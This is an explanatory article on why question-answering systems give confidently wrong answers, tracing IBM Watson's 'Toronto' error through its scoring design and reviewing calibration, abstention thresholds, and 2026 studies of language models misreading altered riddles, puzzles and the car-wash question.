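# Confident wrong answers from question-answering systems, and how to check them against outside facts

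## What does it mean for a question-answering system to be confidently wrong?

In February 2011, Watson, a computer system IBM built to play the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*, answered "Toronto" to a clue in the category "U.S. Cities". The clue described a city whose largest airport is named after a World War II hero and whose second largest is named after a World War II battle. The correct response was Chicago.

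Watson won the contest all the same, with $77,147 against $24,000 for its nearest human opponent, according to IBM's *Watson, ‘Jeopardy!’ champion*. The slip became famous because it was an odd one. A person who missed that clue would more likely have named the wrong American city. David Ferrucci, who led the project, suggested that the machine probably had not registered that the city had to be in America, an explanation reported in Time's *Why Did Watson Think Toronto Is A U.S. City on ‘Jeopardy!’?*

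A question-answering system, such as Watson, takes a question in ordinary language and returns an answer, whereas a search engine returns a list of documents. *Retrieving and Reading*, a survey of the field (Zhu, Lei and colleagues, 2021), gives the example "When was Barack Obama born?", to which such a system replies only "4 August 1961". Users don't have to read the documents, but they also don't see where the documents disagree, so they can't tell from the answer alone whether the date is wrong.

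### From pipelines to language models

Baseball is commonly considered the first question-answering system. In 1961 it answered questions about American baseball games from a small, carefully structured store of facts. LUNAR did the same for chemical analyses of Moon rocks in 1973. The modern problem, answering questions on any subject from a large collection of ordinary text, dates from 1999, when the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a recurring public test of search technology, opened a question-answering track. At first, systems returned five snippets of news text that probably contained the answer. Zhu and colleagues note that from 2002 systems had to return the exact answer.

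Systems of that period worked as pipelines. An analysis stage turned the question into search terms and predicted the answer type, such as a date for "when" or a person for "who". A search stage then fetched documents, and an extraction stage looked through them for something of that type. Mistakes in the analysis stage carried through to the later stages because they searched for and selected answers based on its output.

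Watson was a much larger version of this design, and *Question Answering over Curated and Open Web Sources* (2020) treats it as an extension of the TREC approach. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) describes the steps. Watson searched its stored texts (it had no web access during play) and listed several hundred candidate answers, which a lightweight filter cut to roughly 100. It then searched again for each remaining candidate, adding the candidate to the query, and more than 50 scoring programs rated the resulting passages on matters such as dates, geography and grammar. A trained model merged the scores and chose the answer. If the right answer never made the candidate list, no later step could recover it. The team aimed to have it among the top 250 candidates for about 85% of questions.

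The next big change was to drop the search. Language models are programs trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next or, for Google's T5, to fill in blanks. In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) trained T5 further on questions and answers alone, with no documents to consult, which they compare to a closed-book exam. Their best version scored 35.2% on a set of real web queries, against 41.5% for the strongest system in their comparison that could look things up. That was close enough to suggest that question-answering systems could be built without search. But they warned that their model "hallucinates realistic-looking answers when it is unsure" and doesn't show where an answer came from.

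Large language models have since become the central component, and the older search components now often support them, as *Prompting is not Enough* (2025) describes. Many chat assistants search the web and pass the results to the model before it answers. This is a form of retrieval, which means fetching documents or database entries and giving them to the system first. In *NanoKnow* (2026), every model in a family of small models became far more accurate when it received a passage containing the answer, though the relative gain was smaller for the larger models.

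In earlier pipeline systems, an engineer could inspect the predicted answer type and the rejected candidates. A language model has no separate stage that settles what kind of answer is needed, so unless it writes out its reasoning, the answer may be the only evidence of a misunderstanding.

### Three sources of error

Some answers that a test marks wrong aren't wrong. Roberts and colleagues checked 150 of T5's supposed errors by hand and agreed with the marking in only 62% of cases. For example, T5 was marked wrong for naming a launch site at Kennedy Space Center as the place where the US launches space shuttles, because the answer key said "florida". Real errors have three main sources.

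One kind of error is misreading, where the system misses or misinterprets a category, condition, premise or word and so answers a different question from the one asked. The standard example is Toronto, which is a real city with a large airport, but the category required a city in the United States.

Confident wrong answers can also come from missing knowledge. When asked what the Ghost of Christmas Present sprinkles from his torch, T5 answered "confetti"; the expected answer was "warmth". Confetti is something people sprinkle, so the answer gives no sign that T5 misinterpreted the question. T5 apparently hadn't stored this detail from Dickens and produced a plausible answer instead.

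Misused evidence is harder to spot, because the system has retrieved the right facts. Ferrucci and colleagues discuss the clue "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974" and a retrieved sentence stating that Ford pardoned Nixon on that date. A scoring program that counts shared words rates "Ford" and "Nixon" almost equally. To rate Nixon clearly higher, a program has to work out who pardoned whom. A system that only counts shared words could easily answer "Ford" and cite an accurate sentence in support.

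Sorting real errors this way takes judgement, and research teams draw the lines in different places. *FARSIQA* (2025) attributes 54.9% of failures in a system for questions about Islam to the step that writes the answer, including replies that were related to the user's question but did not answer it. Another 27.9% were retrieval failures, mostly because the document collection had nothing on the topic. *KLEAR* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to sort 5,808 wrong answers from three Korean models into failures of knowledge and failures to apply it. On questions that needed only recall, 69.8% of the errors were failures of knowledge. On questions where the model also had to judge whether a rule fitted the case, or which rule did, the two kinds were about equally common. The "application" category in *KLEAR* includes both overlooked conditions and faulty reasoning, which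 are separate categories here.

A fairly direct way to test whether missing knowledge caused an error is to supply the knowledge and see if the error goes away. Kim and colleagues did this, and many failures remained. *Beyond Retrieval Failure* (2026) reports a similar result for questions that require chaining several facts together. In one setup, an improved search method found more of the needed evidence, but the system still gave wrong answers about as often. The number of wrong answers for which a needed passage was missing fell from 383 to 274, while the total number of wrong answers fell only from 577 to 572.

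A model can fail in different ways even when it has the evidence it needs. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026) counts cases where the correct name was in the retrieved text, but the model picked a different name from it, answered too vaguely, or merged several names into one false claim. Outright misreading of a source may be rarer. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), which examines groups of language models working on a question together, the models ignored or failed to share a relevant result in 300 recorded runs and misinterpreted a relevant result in 14 runs.

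### Confidence as a number and confidence as a tone

Confidence, in the technical sense, is the probability that a system assigns to its answer being right. Watson computed this probability for every candidate answer. Murdock and Tesauro explain in *Statistical Approaches to Question Answering in Watson* that the system multiplied each piece of evidence by a weight, added the results to get a total E, and converted E into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−E)). A large positive total gives a probability near 1, a large negative total gives one near 0, and a total of zero gives one half. The weights came from about 25,000 old *Jeopardy!* clues with known answers, so the probability was based on which kinds of evidence had accompanied right answers in the past.

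Calibration is how closely a system's confidence matches how often it is right. When a well-calibrated system gives answers at 80% confidence, 80% of them are right. Checking this takes a large batch of answers, because a single answer can't show whether a system is well calibrated.

A system's tone need not match its confidence score. With Watson, the two agreed. Its answer appeared on screen as "What is Toronto?????", and IBM explains the five question marks as a sign of low confidence. Watson gave Toronto a score of 14% and Chicago 11%, according to the journalist Stephen Baker, quoted in Mind Matters (2019). So the best-known case of a machine being confidently wrong was not one, at least by Watson's own estimate. Language models, by contrast, can produce the same fluent, assured sentence for a guess as for a fact they have seen many times, partly because training and testing tend to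 reward guessing. A reader who sees only the sentence may be unable to tell which it is.

A question-answering system is "confidently wrong" when it gives a wrong answer with a high confidence score, or when it words a wrong answer without any hint of doubt. Better wording could fix the second problem if the system had a reliable confidence score to report. The first problem is deeper because the score itself is wrong.

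### Precision against the share of questions answered

A good confidence estimate is valuable even if it doesn't improve the answers. Ferrucci and colleagues show why with two imaginary systems that each get 40% of all questions right. The systems differ only in how well their confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

Suppose there are 100 questions. The system with perfect confidence estimates ranks its 40 right answers above its 60 wrong ones. If it answers only the 50 questions at the top of its ranking, it gets 40 right and 10 wrong. Its precision, meaning the share it gets right out of those it chooses to answer, is 80%. The other system's confidence carries no information, so any 50 questions it picks will contain about 20 right answers, and its precision stays at 40% however few it attempts. The same arithmetic gives the rest of the curve:

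| Share of questions answered | Precision with perfect confidence estimates | Precision with uninformative ones |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 40% |
| 40% | 100% | 40% |
| 50% | 80% | 40% |
| 80% | 50% | 40% |
| 100% | 40% | 40% |

Real systems fall in between. PIQUANT, an older IBM system, got 13% of 500 *Jeopardy!* clues right overall, and only 47% of the 5% where its confidence was highest. When Watson answered 70% of questions, about 70% of its answers were right by the end of 2008, and about 85% by 2010. For comparison, Ken Jennings answered an average of 62% of the clues during his 74-game winning streak and got 92% of those right.

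This curve measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Calibration is a different property: how closely confidence matches the share of answers that are right. If the uninformative system reports 40% confidence on every question, it is perfectly calibrated, because 40% of its answers are right, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to trust. Another system might report 99% on every right answer and 90% on every wrong one, which separates them perfectly but greatly overstates the wrong ones. Researchers therefore tend to measure the two properties separately. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) reports an average gap between confidence and results of 9.1 percentage points for models trained to rely on supplied text instead of recalled facts, against 12.8 for an ordinary model of the same kind. A second score is based on the same curve as the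 precision curve, but with the error rate plotted in place of precision as the share of questions answered grows. Lower is better, and the score improved from 0.238 to 0.191.

### From a number to a decision

A system needs a threshold to act on its confidence. It answers when its confidence is above the threshold and otherwise abstains, meaning it declines to answer or asks what the user means. Raising the threshold moves the system leftward along the curve, toward fewer answers and higher precision.

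How confident a system should be before it answers depends on how bad a mistake would be. In *Jeopardy!* a wrong answer loses as much as a right one wins. With probability p of being right on a clue worth v dollars, the expected gain from answering is pv − (1 − p)v, which is positive only when p is above one half. Lenchner (2011), in *Knowing what it knows*, reports that Watson's usual threshold was 50%. If a wrong answer is c times as bad as a right one is good, and abstaining neither gains nor loses anything, the break-even point is c/(1 + c), so c = 9 calls for 90% confidence and c = 99 calls for 99%. The threshold can also depend on the state of the game. Lenchner adds that if Watson was leading and could lose only by answering wrongly, it would stay silent at any level of confidence.

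By that rule, Watson should not have answered "Toronto", and Baker thinks it would not have buzzed on a normal clue. But this clue came in the final round, where every player has to respond, so Watson gave the answer at only 14% confidence.

All of this assumes that the confidence number is reliable for the question at hand, but the same system produces both the number and the answer. Watson's confidence estimate was fitted to past clues, which is little evidence of how it would do on very different questions. The general worry is brittleness, where a system performs well on familiar inputs but fails sharply after a small change that would not trouble a competent person. Cummings (2021), in *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings*, gives the example of speech software that understands a speaker from New York City but fails on the same sentence from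 someone in Appalachia. A confidence estimate can be brittle in the same way, and stay high when accuracy has dropped.

This is why there is interest in external checks, which compare an answer with something the system did not produce, such as a record, a measurement, a test run, a proof checker or a real outcome. These checks vary a lot in quality. One old method, which Zhu and colleagues describe as simple but fairly effective, is to search the web for the question's terms together with the proposed answer and count the documents that contain both. In an example from the Watson team, the question is which country shares Chile's longest land border. Bolivia scored higher on simple search measures because its border dispute with Chile had been in the news so often. Counting documents would probably go wrong in the same way, whereas a table of measured border lengths gives the correct answer,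 Argentina.

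## Why did Watson answer "Toronto" to a clue about U.S. cities?

Watson answered "Toronto" because it found little evidence for any city, and because its design treated the category title as a hint that other evidence could outweigh. Chicago was a close second. IBM's researchers published enough about how Watson worked to follow the clue through most of the steps. But accounts of the match give only the final confidence figures, so what happened inside some of the steps has to be inferred.

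### The clue, step by step

Watson began by looking in the clue for the word that names the kind of thing wanted, such as "conveyance" in a clue about "this conveyance". In *A Comparison of Hard Filters and Soft Evidence for Answer Typing* (2012), Welty, Murdock and colleagues reported that about 15% of the 20,000 clues they analysed had no specific word for the answer type. The airport clue has none either. It begins "Its largest airport is named for a World War II hero", and "its" could refer to a city, a country or an island. Only the title "U.S. Cities" narrowed that down.

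The other half of the clue, "its second largest, for a World War II battle", leaves out the noun "airport" and the verb "is named", which readers supply from the first half. Chris Welty, one of the Watson researchers, suggested afterwards that the machine may have failed to parse this part. If so, it lost the more useful half, because Chicago's second airport, Midway, has the same name as the battle. Stephen Baker, who wrote a book about the project, said in an interview with Roell, *The best books on Watson*, that Watson probably never connected the airport with the Battle of Midway.

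Watson then searched for candidate answers. It didn't restrict them by type at this stage, so a mistake about the type could not eliminate the right answer. In tests by Welty and colleagues, the right answer was among the top 500 candidates for 87% of clues. Chicago must have been among the candidates for this clue, since Watson later gave it a score. But the clue made a poor search query. The New Atlantis (2011) pointed out in a review of Watson's mistakes that no word in the clue or the category has a strong, specific link to Chicago. A person makes the connection through the name O'Hare, which belongs to both Chicago's main airport and the war hero Edward O'Hare, but the clue doesn't include that name.

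Watson then scored each candidate on more than 100 kinds of evidence. The scoring programs worked independently, and any of them could fail on a given candidate. The team hoped that more of them would succeed for the right answer than for any other.

Answer type was one of these kinds of evidence. The team called its method type coercion. Given the candidate "Toronto" and the type "U.S. city", a type scorer would go through four steps:

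1. Look up "Toronto" in a reference source such as Wikipedia, which means choosing among the places with that name.
2. Find the source's equivalent of "U.S. city".
3. Retrieve the types recorded for the Toronto it chose.
4. Compare those types with the one wanted.

The result was a number from −1 (wrong type) to 1 (right type), with 0 for unknown.

Watson had 14 of these type scorers, and most could not give a negative score. One exception used about 200 general rules about incompatible types, such as that a person is not a country. Rules that general probably did not separate Canadian cities from American ones. Another exception had lists for 50 common types, including countries, U.S. states and U.S. presidents, and marked down any candidate missing from the relevant list. Welty and colleagues don't mention a list of U.S. cities.

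Watson also adjusted each type score by its confidence that it had identified the right type. If that confidence was low, a scorer could correctly reject Toronto and still have little effect on the result.

Finally, Watson used the logistic formula from the previous section to combine the weighted scores into one confidence value. The weights depended on the kind of question, including whether it had a type word.

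### Ferrucci's explanation and its gaps

David Ferrucci blamed the category title. He told Markoff (2011), in *Computer Wins on 'Jeopardy!'*, that in the data, categories with titles like "U.S. Cities" often had answers that were countries, European cities or mayors, so "we had very little confidence that that's the distinguishing feature". In Baker's example of a misleading title, a clue in a category about American novelists might describe a masterpiece about a young man named Holden Caulfield, and the right response would be a novel, *The Catcher in the Rye*, rather than a novelist.

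According to Time, Watson probably hadn't identified that the city had to be in America. Markoff's explanation is slightly different: Watson processed the category but gave it little weight, which fits the published design better. The difference matters for preventing such errors, because better language analysis would not help a system that already identifies the condition but gives it little weight.

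Lenchner explains that Watson checked its interpretation of a category against the correct answers to earlier clues. After two or three answers like Denver or Boston, Watson would presumably have given more weight to the category title "U.S. Cities." But Final Jeopardy, the closing round, has only one clue, so Watson had no earlier answers to learn from.

*IBM's Watson Wins in 'Jeopardy,' Needs Lessons in U.S. Geography* (Rashid, 2011) summarises a longer explanation that Ferrucci gave on an IBM blog. He added that several U.S. cities are named Toronto, and that the Canadian Toronto has a baseball team in the American League. The shared name could have affected the type scoring, because a scorer that looked up "Toronto" and found the one in Illinois would report a match. Toronto, Illinois is too small to have an airport, as Time noted. But the scoring programs worked independently, so one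 could have matched the Illinois city while another matched the Canadian city's airports.

Ferrucci listed these likely factors after the event and didn't quantify any of them. They mainly explain why Watson failed to rule Toronto out. They don't explain why Toronto ranked above every other city in the world, and the airport evidence is weak. Toronto's main airport is named after Lester Pearson, a Canadian prime minister who won the Nobel Peace Prize. His military career was in World War I and ended when a London bus ran him over, according to Mind Matters' *Why did Watson think Toronto was in the U.S.A.?* (2019). The city's smaller airport is named after Billy Bishop, a fighter pilot in the same war. Perhaps some programs gave partial credit because "World War I" and "World War II" are spelled almost identically, but no published score confirms this.

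Mind Matters quotes another explanation from Eric Nyberg, a Carnegie Mellon researcher who worked on Watson. He said a person would have considered Toronto and rejected it because it is Canadian, but Watson didn't have that type of comparative knowledge. This is hard to reconcile with the sources Watson used. Its type scorers drew on the first sentences of Wikipedia articles, so Watson almost certainly had access to the fact that Toronto is in Canada, but it had no rule that made this fact decisive.

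One way to test the category explanation would be to reword the clue. Ferrucci said that Watson would have given U.S. cities more weight if the clue had included the words "U.S. city". A reader's comment under the article in The New Atlantis says IBM staff claimed that Watson gets the reworded clue right. That would be the closest thing to an experiment on the Toronto answer, but the report is second-hand. Even if it is true, it doesn't isolate the effect of the category, because Watson also used the type word as a search term and the new wording would have changed which passages it found.

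### How a correct type score can lose

Type evidence can favor the correct answer without changing which one the system picks, as a small calculation shows. If the logistic formula alone produced the reported 14% for Toronto and 11% for Chicago, their evidence totals were about −1.8 and −2.1, a gap of only 0.3. The first three rows of this table are invented, with numbers chosen to produce those totals.

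| | Toronto | Chicago |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value for any candidate (invented) | −3.0 | −3.0 |
| Text linking the city to airports and the war (invented) | +1.4 | +0.8 |
| Fit with "U.S. Cities" (invented) | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| Total | −1.8 | −2.1 |
| Confidence | 14% | 11% |

In this example, the type evidence correctly counts against Toronto and in favour of Chicago. But it gives Chicago an advantage of only 0.3, while the other evidence gives Toronto an advantage of 0.6. Doubling the weight of the category would produce a tie at 12%, and tripling it would put Chicago ahead by 13% to 10%.

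A heavier weight on the category would have spared IBM the embarrassment, but Watson would have answered Chicago with a confidence of only 13% and little more reason to choose it. Baker seems right that Watson did not come up with the answer and that Toronto was its guess.

The team also couldn't set the weights for one clue alone, because a tripled weight would also apply to clues where the title misleads, like the one about Holden Caulfield. A team can measure whether stricter use of the answer type helps on balance, and IBM's researchers measured a version of this.

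### Why Watson did not exclude foreign cities

Watson's team tried and gave up the obvious remedy, which is to identify the answer type and then consider only candidates of that type. Many older question-answering systems worked this way, and Watson did too at first, because IBM already had such a system. Welty and colleagues describe why the team abandoned it.

IBM's existing system recognised over 100 answer types, a large number for the field at the time, but they covered less than half of the clues. *Jeopardy!* used about 5,000 different type words in 20,000 clues, and about one in eight clues in later samples contained a new one. One clue called a horror film a "scarefest". The system found the right type in the question about 70% of the time, and it labelled the right answer with that type about 70% of the time. Both steps would therefore succeed together only about 49% of the time,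 so the system would have missed about half of the answers even on clues that its types covered.

Baker gives the simpler example of a clue that asks for a male rock star of the 1970s who sang "School's Out". A program that ruled out every name on a list of women's names would never consider Alice Cooper.

Welty and colleagues measured the effect of filtering by running 3,500 unseen clues through four versions of Watson that generated candidates in the same way. The first had no type scoring. The second used the old type recogniser as a hard filter, discarding every candidate that the recogniser did not label with the right type. The third used the same recogniser as soft evidence, so its output was one score among many. The fourth used all the type scorers as soft evidence. The researchers then repeated the comparison on a stripped-down Watson that relied almost entirely on search results.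 The table gives the share of clues each version got right.

| Use of type information | Full Watson | Stripped-down Watson |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.5% | 50.0% |
| Old recogniser as a hard filter | 55.3% | 45.9% |
| Old recogniser as soft evidence | 67.9% | 53.8% |
| All type scorers as soft evidence | 70.4% | 58.5% |

The two versions with the old recogniser are the most useful to compare because they differed only in how they used the same type information. Using it as soft evidence raised the full system's accuracy by 2.4 points, while using it as a filter lowered accuracy by 10.2 points, or about 360 extra wrong answers. The filter also lowered precision on the 70% of clues with the highest confidence, to 74.9%, compared with 81.4% with no type scoring and 87.4% with all the type scorers.

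The researchers' explanation is that a right answer cannot be recovered once a filter removes it. If the recogniser mislabelled a right answer but it remained a candidate, strong evidence of other kinds could still bring it to the top. This also explains why the filter did less harm to the stripped-down Watson, which had less of that other evidence. The team could not show any advantage for soft evidence until their system reached about 50% accuracy, and they consider a filter reasonable for weaker systems.

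This is good evidence against the filter Welty and colleagues tested, but weaker evidence against a filter that would have stopped "Toronto". The recogniser covered many types and made frequent mistakes. A complete list of U.S. cities, applied only when the category title plainly calls for a U.S. city, would be much narrower, and they did not test anything like it. They also don't give separate results for clues whose type appears only in the category title.

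If a filter had removed "Toronto", Watson would have answered "Chicago", its second choice. But matching names against a list of U.S. cities might not have removed it, because there are U.S. towns called Toronto. The filter would have to work out which Toronto the airport evidence was about, which is harder than checking a list.

The experiment also counted all wrong answers equally. By that measure, "Toronto" is no worse than "Detroit". IBM cared about the difference, and Baker says the project had a group, known as the "dumb team", whose job was to steer Watson away from embarrassing mistakes. A filter that prevents the most damaging errors could be worth having even if it slightly lowers overall accuracy, but an accuracy score doesn't measure how damaging the remaining errors are.

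### A forced guess and a small bet

Watson's confidence in "Toronto" was low, but reports differ on how low. Baker puts it at 14%. At a university panel during the week of the broadcasts, members of the Watson team gave almost the same figures as Baker, about 13% for Toronto and 11% for Chicago. Rashid puts the confidence in Toronto at about 30%, but this may have been confused with the figure for another clue in that game, about items stolen from a museum in 2003. Rashid's article gives 32% for that response, which Watson got right after announcing that it was going to guess. Baker's figure is better supported, and even 30% is well below Watson's usual threshold.

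Watson had to respond in Final Jeopardy. According to Baker, the team had considered programming it to say that it didn't know, but decided to let it guess. This made sense in the game because a player who leaves the final clue blank loses the bet, just as with a wrong answer. A 14% chance of being right was better than none, and the only risk in guessing was to IBM's reputation.

Watson bet $947 of its $36,681. Players in Final Jeopardy write down their bets before they see the clue, as Tesauro, Gondek and colleagues (2013) explain in *Analysis of Watson’s Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!*, so doubts about its answer can't explain the small bet. Several news reports nevertheless took the bet as a sign of self-knowledge. Discover's *Jeopardy, Day 2*, quoting New Scientist, says that the machine bet less than $1,000 because it was unsure of its answer, and Rashid gives much the same explanation.

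Watson based its bet on the category title and the state of the match, using a calculation that the IBM researcher Gerald Tesauro describes in *Watson's wagering strategies*. A statistical model, based on Watson's results in thousands of old Final Jeopardy categories, used features of the category title to predict how likely Watson was to get the clue right. Watson combined that estimate with models of how human players bet and how often they are right. It then calculated its chances in the match for every legal bet and chose the best one after allowing for risk. Tesauro and colleagues add that the goal for this match was to maximise the probability of finishing first plus half the probability of finishing second.

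A small bet made sense for Watson whether or not it could answer the clue. The match consisted of two games with combined scores, and this was the end of the first. Brad Rutter had $5,400 and Ken Jennings $2,400, according to IEEE Spectrum, so both would have remained far behind even if they had doubled their money. If Watson had bet everything and lost, it would have started the second game with nothing. The category title, "U.S. Cities", may have lowered the bet further, but the published accounts don't give the model's estimate for that category.

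### Other errors in the match

Watson gave other answers of the wrong type, and some are harder to excuse than Toronto. One clue was about the theft of paintings by Braque, Matisse and three other artists from a museum in Paris, and contestants had to name the art period the museum was devoted to. Watson answered "Picasso". IEEE Spectrum reports that the right answer was on Watson's list, but with a low probability.

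Ferrucci's explanation for "Toronto" doesn't apply to "Picasso", because the clue itself included the words "this art period". The most likely explanation is that Picasso's close association with Braque and Matisse outweighed the type evidence, much as in the invented example above. The clue also came in the ordinary part of the game, where Watson could have stayed silent. It buzzed, so its confidence had presumably passed the threshold. "Picasso" is therefore a much better example of a confident wrong answer than "Toronto".

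Another clue asked for the anatomical oddity of George Eyser, an American gymnast who won a gold medal in 1904. Jennings wrongly answered that Eyser had only one hand, and Watson then answered "leg". Eyser was missing a leg, so Watson had found the relevant body part, but as MIT Technology Review's *Watson on Jeopardy Part 2* points out, a leg is an anatomical part and not an oddity. The host, Alex Trebek, at first accepted the answer. From a human player, "leg" would have been a natural correction of Jennings's answer. But Watson couldn't hear the other players, so its answer didn't show that it had understood the question, and the judges reversed the decision.

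The closest parallel to the Toronto error came in the category "Name the Decade". One clue mentioned the life sentence of Klaus Barbie, a Nazi war criminal, and the first use of DNA to convict a criminal. No word in the clue indicated the type of answer, so only the category title showed that it had to be a decade. According to The New Atlantis, none of Watson's top three candidates was a decade. In the category "Computer Keys", Watson answered a clue describing a loose-fitting dress with "chemise", which fits the description but is not a key. The correct response was "shift". These cases make Ferrucci's account of the Toronto error more believable because they show that Watson gave category titles too little weight on other clues too.

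The low weight Watson gave to titles cannot explain all of its type errors. One clue asked for the term for entering a private place to listen secretly to conversations. Watson's leading candidate was "eavesdropper", at 79%, more than five times its confidence in Toronto. The correct word, "eavesdropping", came second at 49%. The figures total more than 100% because Watson scored each candidate on its own evidence, and two forms of the same word will match largely the same passages. Only the grammar of the definition, which describes an act and not a person, separates them.

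## Do today's language models still misread questions?

Language models from the first half of 2026 still misread some simple questions, although the best misread them much less often than models from a year or two earlier. They are easier to study than Watson was, because a researcher can take a question that a model answers correctly, change one thing and ask again. If the change reverses the right answer but the model's answer stays the same, the model has probably answered the original question.

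### One misleading sentence

In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) ran an influential early experiment on systems that answered questions by picking out words from a Wikipedia paragraph. They changed the paragraphs but kept the questions the same. One question was which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the paragraph included the fact that John Elway won that game at 38. A leading system of the time answered correctly. After the researchers added a sentence about a quarterback called Jeff Dean, who had jersey number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", the system answered "Jeff Dean".

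To draft these sentences, a program changed names, numbers and adjectives in the question to make it about something else, then combined the altered question with a made-up answer of the same type as the true one to form a statement. Paid workers then fixed the grammar and removed any sentence that contradicted the true answer.

The score measures how many words the system's answer shares with the expected one. Across sixteen systems, the average fell from 75% to 36% when the sentence was added. This scoring was somewhat harsh, because each system faced up to five versions of the added sentence and only the most damaging one counted. With one version picked at random, the average was about 46%. People given a random version scored 89%, down from 93% without the added sentence.

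Jia and Liang called the weakness overstability. The systems treated a sentence about a different game as if it were about the right one because most of the words matched. Those systems are obsolete, but experiments keep finding that current models make a similar mistake. When a question shares most of its words with a famous question, they often give the famous question's answer.

### Familiar puzzles with one condition changed

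*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models on 30 riddles and on versions of them changed as little as possible to remove the trick, putting both versions to the models ten times each. One riddle asks how a cowboy can ride into town on Sunday, stay one night and ride out on Sunday. The usual answer is that his horse is called Sunday. In the changed version he rides out on Monday, so there is nothing to explain.

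The models got 84.9% of the original riddles right but only 50.7% of the altered ones. In 90.8% of their wrong answers to altered riddles, they answered as if the riddle still contained a trick. The researchers also tested how well each model had memorized the originals by giving it the first 40% of a riddle's words and asking it to continue. The first column of figures below shows the share of riddles that each model completed almost word for word.

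| | Riddles recalled | Original riddles right | Altered riddles right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 94.3% | 47.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 27% | 89.3% | 46.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30% | 78.0% | 39.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 3% | 73.5% | 50.7% |
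| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 73.4% | 50.4% |
| 100 people | – | 50.5% | 80.5% |

Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest on the original questions but lowest on the altered versions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did well on both. Fascendini and colleagues ran every model without its extended reasoning mode, in which a model works through a problem at length before answering, so these scores probably understate what the models can do.

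Probability puzzles leave less room than riddles for argument about the right answer. In the classic Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, one hiding a car and the other two hiding goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens a different door to show a goat, then offers the contestant the chance to switch to the remaining door. Switching wins two times in three, because the first pick is wrong two times in three, and whenever it is wrong, the car is behind the remaining door.

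In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026) rewrote the puzzle so that the answer reverses. The doors hide a car and two sheep. One sheep belongs to a billionaire who would pay a great deal to get it back, so the contestant wants this "golden sheep" and not the car. The host knows where the car is but can't tell the sheep apart. After the contestant picks a door, the host opens at random one of the other doors that hide a sheep, and the contestant sees that it is the ordinary one. Should the contestant switch?

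Imagine 600 games. Each of the three prizes is behind the chosen door in 200 of them.

| Behind the chosen door | Games | Games in which the host shows the ordinary sheep |
|---|---|---|
| Golden sheep | 200 | 200 |
| Car | 200 | 100 |
| Ordinary sheep | 200 | 0 |

If the contestant has picked the golden sheep, the other doors hide the car and the ordinary sheep, so the host has to show the ordinary one. If the contestant has picked the car, both sheep are behind the other doors, and the host shows the ordinary one half of the time. If the contestant has picked the ordinary sheep, the host can only show the golden one, which isn't what happened. That leaves 300 games that fit what the contestant saw. The golden sheep is behind the chosen door in 200 of them, so staying wins two times in three and switching wins one in three.

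The answer reverses because the host no longer avoids revealing the prize. In the classic puzzle he never opens the door with the car, which makes the other closed door a better bet. He still avoids the car in the altered puzzle, but the contestant wants the golden sheep instead. If the sheep had been behind one of the other doors, the host would often have revealed it, so not seeing it makes the chosen door more likely to have it.

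Several models answered "switch", which is the answer to the puzzle that this one resembles. This suggests that they misread the question, but a model could also notice every condition and then miscalculate, and one puzzle isn't enough to rule that out.

The rest of the study supports the same conclusion. Avena and colleagues tested eight pairs of models, one of each pair with step-by-step reasoning and one without. The models averaged 96% on 50 textbook exercises and 59% on 20 problems designed to mislead intuition, where the best score was 84%, from ChatGPT 5.4 with reasoning switched on. The gap may be partly because the second set was harder. A cleaner comparison is between well-known paradoxes and disguised versions with the same mathematics. Nearly every model solved the well-known versions almost perfectly, but accuracy dropped by more than 20% on the disguised ones. The true effect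 of the disguise may be larger, because some of the stronger models identified the original puzzle anyway.

### Details that distract

Many language models recommended walking when asked whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The person should drive, because the car has to be there. The question circulated widely in 2026 because so many models made this mistake. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) reproduces answers from Gemini and DeepSeek that list the drawbacks of driving such a short distance. One of these answers calls the question "trickier than it sounds" and still recommends walking.

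*The Model Says Walk* (2026) tested seven models on six wordings of the question. Six models preferred walking every time, and even the least one-sided of those six favoured it by average odds of about 9 to 1. Removing the distance from the question moved every model towards driving, which suggests that the stated distance caused much of the error.

The study's most informative test varied the distance and compared the results with those for a trip to a coffee shop, where no car is needed. Distance would make no difference to a model that treated the need to bring the car as decisive, but all seven models grew less inclined to walk as the distance increased, in much the same pattern as for the coffee shop. Needing the car only made them more inclined to drive, by roughly the same amount at every distance. Even GPT-OSS-120B, the one model that usually got the question right, followed this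 pattern, and it did so well because its preference had shifted far enough towards driving.

Watson treated the category "U.S. Cities" in a similar way because IBM's team had designed it to. The language models learned to weigh a car wash against a distance during training, without anyone designing them to.

The models already have the relevant fact. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the car-wash question 20 times under each of several conditions. With the bare question, it never gave the right answer, which is to drive. When Jo supplied details such as the car's model and where it was parked, it was right 30% of the time. When Jo told it to set out the situation and the task before choosing an action, it was right 85% of the time. Setting these out first evidently helped more than extra facts did.

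That remedy worked much less well inside long sets of instructions. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) repeated the test on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. Given the same instruction on its own, the model answered correctly 100 times out of 100. With the instruction inside two long sets of instructions like those companies give their chatbots, it answered correctly 0 times out of 20 for one set and 6 out of 20 for the other.

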